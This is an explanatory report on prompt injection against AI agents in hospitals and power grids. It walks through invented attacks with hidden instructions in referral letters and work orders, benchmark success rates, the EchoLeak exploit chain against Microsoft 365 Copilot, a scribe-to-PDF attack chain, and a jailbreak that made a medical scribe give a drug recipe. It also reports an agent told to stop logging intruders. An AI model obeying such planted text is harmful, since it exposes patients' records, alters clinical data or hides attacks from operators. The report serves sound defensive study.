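# Malicious prompts against AI agents in hospitals and power grids: consequences and safeguards

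## What is a malicious prompt, and why might an AI agent obey it?

A malicious prompt is text that someone writes to make a language model act for them instead of for the people who run or use it. Security researchers call the technique prompt injection. The damage is limited if the model can only produce text for a person to read. It can be much greater if the model is part of an AI agent, which connects a language model to software tools and chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. An agent in a hospital might query patient records, and one at an electricity company might issue switching commands. Agents already have a growing role in critical infrastructure, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

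Two invented cases show how an attack could work. In the first, a family doctor's practice sends a hospital a referral letter about a patient with chest pain. The hospital's agent reads incoming letters, opens the matching record and drafts a reply with an appointment and a summary of recent results. Somebody has added an instruction to the letter, in white type on a white background, to put several other patients' records into the reply and copy it to an outside address. A clerk who opened the file wouldn't see the instruction, but the software that extracts the text would pass it to the agent with the rest of the letter.

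In the second case, a contractor files a work order with a grid operator for maintenance on a voltage regulator, a device that keeps the voltage on a line within limits. An agent reads the order, checks the state of the equipment and prepares the settings for the job. Contractors usually use the notes field to mention locked gates and access roads, but this one also contains a new target voltage, phrased like a routine engineering remark, and a false assurance that the control room has approved it. As in the first case, the attacker didn't need a password.

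### The agent's loop

The model at the centre of an agent takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the tokens available to it at a given moment make up its context. Ordinary software does the rest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a review of 78 papers on attacks and defences, divide the cycle into six steps. For the referral letter they would run like this:

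1. The software puts the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request into the context. Here the request is to deal with the morning's letters.
2. Some agents then search a document store, perhaps for the hospital's referral guidelines, and add what they find.
3. The model may write out some reasoning about what to do next.
4. The model writes a tool call, a structured request to other software that names a tool and the values to give it. The first call might open the letter.
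5. The surrounding software carries out the call.
6. The result, in this case the whole text of the letter, goes into the context, and the cycle returns to step 2.

On the next pass, the model chooses its tool call based on a context that contains the developer's rules, the clerk's request and the letter, including the white line. If it writes a call to open another patient's record, the software in step 5 receives a correctly formed request, identical to one that a doctor's question would have produced. That record then enters the context, and a later call can send it out, so a single planted sentence can lead to a whole chain of actions.

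Wang and colleagues point out that a conventional program takes different kinds of input through separate interfaces. An agent keeps them all in one memory, where only textual separators divide the developer's text from a stranger's.

### Why the model has no firm line between instructions and data

Engineers have faced a similar problem with databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL into a form field meant for something else, such as a surname. A carelessly written program pastes the fragment into its own query, and the database runs it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the surname separately, so the database engine never interprets the slot's contents as a command.

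Prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. He calls the comparison dangerous because it can lead people to expect a similar fix. A database engine processes instructions and data differently, so an engineer can enforce the difference. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can label the untrusted text, or train the model to rank real instructions above anything that resembles one, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't separate instructions from data.

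The usual labels are role tags, which mark whether a passage comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool. Training is supposed to teach the model to follow instructions in user text and to treat tool text only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags have that effect inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags differed, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then took text written by real users and tagged it as tool output, as an injected command would be. Across four models, the probe gave that text a 76–88% probability of being user text and never more than 20% of being tool output, so the text's style influenced how the models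 represented its role more than the tag did.

This internal confusion also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the agent complied 2% of the time when the injected command registered least strongly as user text inside the model, and 70% when it registered most strongly. Ye and colleagues probed four models of moderate size, so larger ones may separate roles better. But a later result fits their explanation that models resist injections mainly by recognising attacks like those in their training. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), researchers in Canada, China and Sweden retrained agents on collections of successful attacks, and in three of four tests the larger collection gave the weaker defence. The researchers attributed this at least partly to repetition, because much of the larger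 collection reworded the same few tricks.

Could enough training close the gap entirely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot. Part of their proof concerns an observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

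error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 when they are distributed identically and 1 when they never overlap. With TV at 0.98 the best possible observer is still wrong once in a hundred guesses. At the model's input some overlap is certain, because a word such as "send" has the same numerical code whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network the code for each word also reflects its surroundings, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of deriving it.

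The proof rules out a guarantee against prompt injection from within the model, but it doesn't show that prompt injection is unbeatable. The error could still be very small, though that is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. The proof also doesn't cover systems in which something outside the model authorises each tool call.

Even perfectly separating instructions from data would not solve the whole problem, because some of the documents an agent reads contain legitimate requests. A referral letter may ask for a repeat blood test or an appointment within two weeks, and a work order is itself an instruction. An agent that ignored every such request would be useless for either job. Wang and colleagues found that many defences score well on existing tests because they suppress this material, then fail on tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads. The agent needs to know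 whether the sender is entitled to make a particular request, and it cannot tell that from the wording. False data can also do harm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that an agent that follows no outside instructions may still copy an attacker's values into a tool call. For example, an attacker could put a wrong allergy in the referral letter or a wrong equipment number in the work order.

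### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types the malicious text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places the text in something the agent will read later, as in both invented cases. The US standards agency NIST (2025) adds that the victim of an indirect attack is often the system's own user, who has done nothing unusual.

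Jailbreaking means getting a model to drop its restrictions on what it will produce, for example to extract instructions for making a drug. Writers disagree about whether it is a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from a foundation that ranks software security risks, says it is. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, criticised NIST in January 2024 for classifying it that way, and NIST's 2025 edition puts both jailbreaking and prompt injection under the broader heading of direct prompting attacks. The distinction is useful for hospitals and grids because safety training against jailbreaks teaches a model to refuse harmful content, and requests to open a patient's record or adjust a voltage do not look harmful. These are routine tasks for the agent, and the only thing wrong with a malicious request to do them is its source.

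Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form to the literature in *Not what you've signed up for*. They demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and on test applications they had built around GPT-4. From the browser's sidebar, Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open, and text on that page could redirect it even if the user couldn't see that text. The paper also lists other routes: web pages and code that a system retrieves by itself, emails to an automated assistant, malicious passages that a user unknowingly copies and pastes, and a short first instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

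Since then the attacks have become harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that an early attack could be as simple as a direct command in an edited Wikipedia article. Newer ones borrow from social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. In a 2025 example, outside researchers sent an email that read like a colleague's follow-up on restructuring paperwork and stated that the reader's assistant was authorised to look up and submit an employee's details. The email worked against ChatGPT in half of the tests. Filters that classify inputs as malicious or ordinary usually miss such messages, because they would have to detect a lie, often without the facts needed to check it. The note in the work order about the control room's approval is the same type of lie.

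Attackers can also make an injection last by planting it in the notes that some agents keep between sessions. The instruction can then take effect weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* describes this as mostly a demonstration by researchers so far.

The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), citing public reporting, warned in March that attackers were already testing the basic technique to steal information and gain access to networks. By August, cybercriminals were developing tools for it, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point described an incident similar to the work-order case to the French site Clubic, in *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* (2026). A business was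 using agents to review its security logs. Intruders wrote an instruction into a free-text field of their web requests, and the agent that read it stopped recording their activity. Merveille did not name the business, so the only evidence for the incident is his account.

### What the agent has permission to do

An attacker who controls the model's tool calls gains only the powers that the agent already has. The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to change that file, but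 the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own and its user's, and no way to keep them apart. His remedy was to make every request carry the specific permission behind it, so that a user who could not write to the billing file could not give the compiler permission to do so either. An agent's tool call normally carries no such permission. It goes out under the agent's own identity, whether the instruction came from a consultant or from a line of white text. David C regards ordinary confused deputies as fixable but language models as "inherently confusable", so the designer has to limit what a confused model can do.

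The standard way to do so is least privilege, which means giving a program or person only the access the task needs. Organisations often grant more for convenience. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar assistant that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. A researcher at the firm Ox Security said of such attacks, "The agent already has the permissions it needs," in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (2026).

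In a hospital, those permissions apply to the electronic health record (EHR), the system that holds patients' notes, test results, prescriptions, allergies and identifying details. Doctors also use it to order drugs and scans. The orders go to the pharmacy or radiology department, and the results come back to the same record for the next person who treats the patient. An agent with read access can therefore disclose what is in the EHR, and one with write access can change information that clinicians later rely on.

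The grid's counterpart is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which operators use to monitor and control equipment spread over a wide area. Substation devices measure voltages, currents and switch positions and send them to a control centre, where software displays the readings and raises alarms. From there, an operator can open a circuit breaker many miles away or change a setpoint, the target value that a controller tries to hold. Someone with read access to SCADA can see the state of the network, while write access lets them operate physical equipment, and opening a breaker may cut off everyone who depends on that line.

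### Three conditions for serious harm

OpenAI analyses attacks in terms of a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The model's own response comes between the two. An attempt therefore causes serious harm only if the malicious text reaches the agent, the agent obeys it, and the agent's permissions allow the act. The chance of harm is found by multiplying the chances of these three steps, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If any of those chances is zero, the attack fails.

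An organisation can limit an AI agent's permissions more easily than it can keep hostile text out or stop the agent from obeying it. Hospitals have to accept letters from outside and grid operators have to accept work orders, so some hostile text will probably get in. Whether the agent obeys it depends on the model and on the attacker's skill and patience. But the organisation sets the permissions itself, in ordinary software that does not depend on how a model reads a sentence. David C advises judging a design by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

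## How often do malicious prompts succeed against current models?

The newest AI models resist most malicious prompts in tests, though even the best still fail sometimes. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the injected instruction achieves its aim. Testers normally give the agent whatever tools the attack needs, so the rate mainly measures how often a model obeys hostile text that has already reached it. The rate also depends heavily on the test, and published rates for one OpenAI model from June 2026 range from almost zero to one in three.

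### Results for the newest models

Google tested two versions of its Gemini 4 model on a benchmark of indirect prompt injections from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against the earlier version, Argon, and never against the later one, Carbon, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, says more cautiously that Argon resists attacks "in most test scenarios".

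An attack success rate of zero can mean that a model is very hard to attack, or that the benchmark has become too easy. In June, Claude Mythos 5 had the best result to date on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Less than five months later, Carbon brought the success rate down to zero. Gray Swan calls this saturation and plans to add new scenarios every quarter through contests like the one described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British governments' AI testing institutes.

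Another security company got higher rates from the same models. For PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, the company took long office tasks from an existing collection, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. It then added attacks modelled on ones that its own threat researchers had found. The attackers' aims were serious ones, including stealing data, installing ransomware and manipulating systems without authorisation. All the models ran at medium effort, with five tries per case. These are some of the results:

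| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95%), in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins are too wide to tell whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 ranks higher, but Carbon's lead over Fable 5.2 is probably real. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, so attacks may well succeed against Mythos 5.2 at a similar rate. PromptArmor, a security vendor, advertises its benchmark as the one on which leading models fail most often. It has an incentive to report high failure rates, while a developer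 testing its own model has an incentive to report low ones. The result for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, matters to hospitals and grid operators that would rather run a model on their own machines than send data to an outside company.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and PromptArmor's results support this. The PromptArmor leaderboard does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found the new version had become less resistant to jailbreaks and had changed which high-risk requests it refuses. But resistance to jailbreaks is a poor predictor of resistance to injections that ask for routine tasks.

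### Why rates from different tests cannot be compared

The June model mentioned above is GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of the injections delivered directly through chat succeeded in OpenAI's tests, and that the rate was higher for those that came through tools and outside content. The security company NeuralTrust reported that OpenAI gave the model a perfect score of 1.000 for attacks through connectors, which link it to outside services, and 0.910 for attacks through function calling (tool calls). If the score is the share of attacks resisted, 9% of the function-calling attacks worked. PromptArmor's rate for the same model was 33.3%.

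Such differences arise partly because tests use different kinds of attacker. The simplest tests replay a fixed collection of known injections, which the developer may have trained the model to recognise. An adaptive attacker sees how the model responds and revises the next attempt. Google has automated this with programs that write and refine injections. Its *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* says that Google makes these attacks as strong as it can because weak ones reveal little about a system's vulnerability. A 1% attack success rate is therefore much less reassuring if the test used a fixed collection than if it used an adaptive attacker.

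The number of attempts and the agent's working environment can matter even more. VentureBeat reported results that Anthropic published in February 2026 for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. As a coding agent in a restricted environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts without any added safeguards. Anthropic also tested it with extended reasoning as an agent that operates a computer through the screen. In that test, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A hospital agent that operates an old records program through the screen is more like this agent than the coding agent.

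Testers also define success differently. In Google's test, the injected email has to extract sensitive information from a range of conversations the attacker has never seen. Gray Swan separately measures whether an attack goes undetected, because users can't protect themselves from attacks they don't notice. Two tests could therefore produce different success rates for an agent that behaved identically in both.

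It can be unclear what a reported success rate is a percentage of. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic allowed an adaptive attacker 200 attempts at each coding scenario and found a success rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that worked, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, but if it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the same attacker would almost always fail.

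A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz notes a large increase in Gemini 4 Argon. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured attack success rate will be lower than the rate in ordinary work.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

Somebody who can send a hospital one letter can usually send more. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is

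1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.5%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is slightly better than even over 139 attempts and about 99.3% over 1,000. A defence that halved p to 0.25% would only reduce the chance over 1,000 attempts to about 92%.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate how quickly repeated attempts succeed. At the 17.8% per-attempt rate for Opus 4.6, it gives a 79% chance of success after eight attempts and near certainty after 40. In Anthropic's test, it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. Repeated attempts on the same task face the same model, tools and safeguards, so if an early attempt fails, later ones will probably fail too. Attacks succeed easily on some tasks and hardly ever on others.

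In an extreme case, one agent in 100 obeys half of all injections and the other 99 never obey any. The average success rate is again 0.5%, but an attacker who picks an agent at random and tries 1,000 times has only a 1% chance of success, because only one agent is vulnerable. For any given average, differences like these between agents reduce the attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts against a randomly chosen one.

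If one organisation in 100 has a weak agent, the security of the other 99 doesn't protect it, and an attacker who tries all 100 will soon find the weak one. Organisations that buy the same product also share its weaknesses, so an injection that works at one hospital may work at many others.

Learning has the opposite effect, because the formula keeps p constant but an adaptive attacker's later attempts should be better than the first ones. How much an outsider can learn depends on how much of the agent's response they can see. The sender of a referral letter may see only the hospital's reply, although someone with access to the same product could practise on it in private. A hospital might also notice hundreds of peculiar letters and block the sender. The 99.3% is therefore not a forecast for any real hospital or grid operator. An organisation would get a better estimate by measuring the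 success rate after many adaptive attempts on its own agent, with its own tools and safeguards.

### What training and filters achieve

Developers can train a model on injected instructions so that it learns to ignore them and carry on with the user's task. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this made Gemini much better at ignoring them, without significantly reducing its performance on normal tasks. In an email test, one adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. The attacker did not need to know how the model worked, only to be able to keep testing and discarding drafts. Google DeepMind said that no model is completely immune and that it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive. Both models are now old, and the rates for Gemini 4 are far lower, although they come from different tests.

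The study of retrained agents that Help Net Security covered in November compared two automated attack tools on a small model, Qwen3-4B. One succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while the other succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection of attacks, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks known to be vulnerable. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed 19 of the 40 tasks and the other version failed 11. The eight-task gap could be chance, but most of the study's other tests found a difference in the same direction.

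They then built a training system called PIPETTE, which rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques instead of rewording old ones. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, a public collection of everyday agent tasks, standard attacks on agents trained this way succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks. With no attack under way, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of its tasks after the training, compared with 61.86% before. However, the check might not stop an agent from recording a false allergy from a referral letter, because the user may have asked it to update the patient's allergies.

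A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks incoming text for injections before the agent acts on it. Google uses such filters on the search results, web pages, emails and files that Gemini reads, according to the company's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*. An organisation can add a filter without retraining anything, but must decide what to do with documents that the filter flags. PromptGuard, one such filter, discards the whole document. Under one attack in the PIPETTE study, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks.

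In a hospital, a filter that throws away a referral letter because of one planted sentence could itself cause harm, since a patient with chest pain may not get an appointment. An attacker could disrupt the hospital this way even if the agent never followed the planted instruction. Sending flagged letters to a clerk would avoid this, but would take up the time that the agent was supposed to save.

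Wang and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off when they tested representative defences for their review, none of which combined strong security, high usefulness and low delay. Published defences have also repeatedly failed against attackers who adapted to them. Google accepts that no detector will catch every injection, so it backs up its filters with fixed rules outside the model that limit which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to.

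### How often attackers try

A hospital or grid operator would also need to know how many attempts to expect, which is harder to measure than how often they succeed. Case reports like the one from Check Point's Adrien Merveille are evidence that attackers use injections against real businesses, but they can't establish how often, because unnoticed attacks go unreported. Researchers can search copies of the public web for planted instructions, but this would miss private documents such as referral letters and work orders. The success rates for coding and office tasks also may not apply to agents that handle medical conversations or grid commands, which researchers have tested separately.

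## How could one prompt expose or alter hospital records?

A malicious prompt can expose hospital records if the agent that obeys it can open them and can also send information out. It can alter records if the agent can write to the chart directly, or if a clinician signs the agent's draft without spotting the change. By late 2026 many hospital agents can read charts, and suppliers are connecting them to email and other outside software. Much, but not all, of what these agents write still goes to a clinician for approval.

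### What hospital agents can read and write

The American company Epic has 43.7% of the market for EHRs in acute-care hospitals, according to TechTarget's *Epic touts interoperability wins*, so its products are a reasonable guide to what hospitals use. TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion* reports that more than 85% of Epic's customers were using its AI in some form by March. That figure includes both hospitals that only use AI to summarise notes and hospitals whose agents book appointments, so it doesn't show how many let agents take actions.

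Epic sells three main assistants. Art drafts clinicians' notes and queues orders. Penny works on billing codes and insurers' approvals for treatment, and Emmie answers patients' questions and helps them book appointments. Jackie Gerhart, Epic's chief medical officer, has also described a tool that reads chest X-ray reports. If a report recommends following up an unexpected finding, the tool can enter the finding in the patient's record and schedule the appointment.

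Emmie has the narrowest access of the three. It can read only what the patient can already see in the online portal, according to *Community Health Network launches Epic’s Emmie in MyChart* (Becker's Hospital Review). An injection that misled Emmie would therefore put only one patient's information at risk, as long as the portal enforced that limit.

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note, are becoming agents too. The Australian-made scribe Heidi became one in October with the release of Heidi II. *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026) describes an agent that moves between record systems, patient portals and email inboxes, reading data and drafting messages for a clinician to sign off. Clinicians can save a series of steps as a routine that runs on a schedule across all their patients. An agent like this could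 read a stranger's email and many patients' charts in one job.

OpenAI's link between ChatGPT and Epic, announced on 1 September, gives the model less power. The link is read-only, each clinician connects through their own Epic account, and it gives access only to records that the clinician could already open, according to Diario TI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare se integra con Epic para analizar historiales médicos*.

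Hospitals can also build their own agents inside Epic with Agent Factory, a drag-and-drop tool announced in March (MedCity News, 2026). ECU Health has an agent that summarises requests to transfer patients and saves an estimated 20 hours a week, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*. Transfer requests usually come from other hospitals, so this agent mainly reads text written by outsiders.

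In October, Epic launched Connectors, which let its assistants and hospitals' own agents read from and act in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Epic does not yet support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI agents to other software, but it plans to offer both incoming and outgoing connections in 2027 (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*).

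Some products are on sale but barely in use. Ergo Visit, which helps doctors prepare for appointments, was live in August at Ochsner Health and with five other physicians, according to TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026). Hospitals also don't switch on every feature. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, is holding off on 50 of Epic's AI features and plans to introduce them gradually, according to Diaz's *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* (2026).

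### The four steps of a leak

In the hypothetical referral letter, the attacker used a line of white text to instruct the hospital's agent to include other patients' records in its reply. This attack works only if the instruction reaches the agent, the agent retrieves the records and puts them in a form that can leave the hospital, and the records then reach the attacker.

For an instruction hidden in a document to reach the model, the hospital must accept the document, and the instruction must survive any processing before the model reads it. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) lists several hiding places, including blank space, invisible characters, images and metadata (descriptive information stored with the file). A fax carries only a picture of the page, so white type and metadata disappear, and the attacker would need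 print that text-recognition software can read. A message through the patient portal keeps its text intact, but the sender needs a patient's account.

**Retrieval.** The agent must be able to open the records the attacker wants, with either its own permissions or those of the clinician it is working for. It also needs a way to find them, such as a search by name or a list of the day's patients. If the software opens only the chart that matches the letter, the attacker can get only that patient's information. An attacker who wrote the letter may already know much of it.

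To expose patient information, the model has to copy it into its output, and any filter on that output has to let it through. The information might go in the body of a reply, an attached file or a web address. A web address has room for a name, a diagnosis and a few test results, but not for a whole chart with scans.

Software or a person has to send out the package of records. An agent with an email tool can do this directly. Otherwise, it might write a link and rely on the user to click it, or save a file in a folder that outsiders can open.

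A remotely loaded image can leak a patient's diagnosis without the user clicking anything. To display the image, an email or chat program requests it from the server named in the image's web address. If the address also contains the diagnosis, the request delivers it to whoever runs the server. The user may see only a broken picture. This works only if the program loads outside images automatically and the hospital's network lets the request out.

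Blocking any one of the four steps is enough to stop the leak, even if the model obeys the injection.

### EchoLeak, a leak without a click

The best-documented example of all four steps comes from office software. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, by sending an employee an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack in *EchoLeak* and showed that it had to get past a separate safeguard at almost every stage.

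The email was worded as an ordinary business request to its human recipient, so Microsoft's injection filter didn't block it. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question about internal work. Copilot then searched the employee's emails and files and loaded the attacker's email into its context along with confidential documents. Following the email's instructions, it wrote an answer containing an image address that included some of the confidential information.

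Microsoft had tried to prevent this in two ways. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The program that displayed the answers loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of those addresses belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other web pages on request. The researchers used that service to send the information to their own server. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, which would have made the source harder to trace.

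The employee had to use Copilot, but didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* reports that the attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files it had fetched, and that organisations using the default settings were very likely at risk. Copilot could open only what the employee could, so an attacker would have gained far more from an executive's account than from a trainee's.

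EchoLeak was a demonstration on a real product, and there is no evidence that criminals used it. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected, Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. The American cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, according to GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities. The flaw was still serious, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

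Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that his team had spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. Microsoft then took five months to fix the vulnerability, partly because its first attempt, in April, was incomplete. A hospital would have depended on Microsoft throughout, because the fix was made on Microsoft's servers.

Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. He argues that the same weakness appears whenever a system combines private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. An agent that opens charts, reads referral letters and writes replies has all three.

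A month after the EchoLeak disclosure, the British family doctor Richard Armitage warned of a similar risk in medicine. In *Prompt injection attacks*, Armitage (2025) argued that a successful attack on an agent in general practice could expose the practice's entire database. This scenario is hypothetical, and it holds only for an agent that can search the whole database. EchoLeak could take only what Copilot had fetched or already had in its context, so a similar attack might expose a few charts at a time and need many repetitions to get them all.

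### An attack chain through an AI scribe

An injection against a scribe can be dangerous even if the scribe has no permission to search the EHR, because other software may act on what the scribe writes. The security company HiddenLayer reached this conclusion after one of its researchers noticed a doctor using a scribe at an appointment in the autumn of 2025. Within two hours, the company had found a chain of weaknesses that led from a patient's document to the vendor's passwords (*The Silent Global Breach*, 2026).

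The attack begins when a clinician imports an outside record, such as a referral letter or a cardiology report, that contains a hidden instruction. The AI scribe reads the whole document and follows the instruction. Its output then goes to a separate service that turns notes into PDF files. That service processed the model's output without checking it, and it had a flaw that let specially written content open files on the vendor's servers. The stolen information could be sent out in a PDF, hidden in a layer or data field that the clinician would never see.

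According to HiddenLayer, the exposed material included passwords for the vendor's databases, credentials for its connections to Epic and other record systems, and two weeks of transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. The scribe documented visits for more than two million patients a week in several countries. Its vendor held the usual security and privacy certifications, but HiddenLayer points out that none of them required protection against prompt injection.

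In this case the PDF service was the confused deputy. It had far more access than the scribe, and it used that access to act on text from a stranger. Limiting the scribe's access to patient records would not have helped much, because the attack didn't rely on it. An ordinary software fix to the PDF service would have stopped this attack chain, even if the model had still followed every injected instruction it read.

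The account deserves some caution because HiddenLayer sells protection for AI systems and doesn't name the vendor, so outsiders can't check the details or hear the vendor's side. The title uses the word "breach", but the account describes a dangerous route that researchers found through a widely used product. HiddenLayer doesn't report that any criminal used the chain or obtained any patient's data.

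### What the Heidi jailbreak showed

Another security company, Mindgard, tested the Heidi scribe by typing prompts into it. Its testers got the model to rewrite the system prompt meant to keep it to its job. The scribe then called itself "Nexus", offered medical diagnoses, and gave out a drug recipe and a guide to stealing a patient's identity, according to the Otago Daily Times. About 1,250 doctors and other front-line staff in New Zealand's emergency departments were using the scribe.

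Heidi and Health New Zealand, the national health service, both replied that no patient data had been exposed. Heidi's head of security, Seb Welsh, said the company had identified the problem and the fixes before Mindgard contacted it. He compared the result to getting any general-purpose AI to produce content it shouldn't. Health New Zealand called it a minor issue confined to a single test session.

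The reply is right about the immediate danger. Someone who jailbreaks a scribe in their own session is already logged in, and the session gives them no access to anyone else's records. The identity-theft guide was general advice that a dishonest doctor could have found elsewhere. The test involved no text from an outsider, no tool call and no route for sending data out, so it demonstrated none of the four steps of a leak.

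The test showed that instructions to the model were too weak to keep the scribe to its purpose. That was a small problem for a product that only wrote notes. It would be a larger one for an agent that can read email inboxes and run routines across a clinician's whole patient list, if only a sentence in its system prompt kept it to the right records. The test jailbroke the earlier scribe, so it doesn't show whether Heidi II depends on such a sentence.

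### How readily agents leak personal data

EchoLeak and the HiddenLayer case show that leaks are possible, but not how often an agent would carry one out. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens at a fictional bank in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*. They used the banking part of AgentDojo, where an agent does jobs such as paying a bill or summarising a statement. The material the agent read contained planted instructions to email the customer's details to the attacker.

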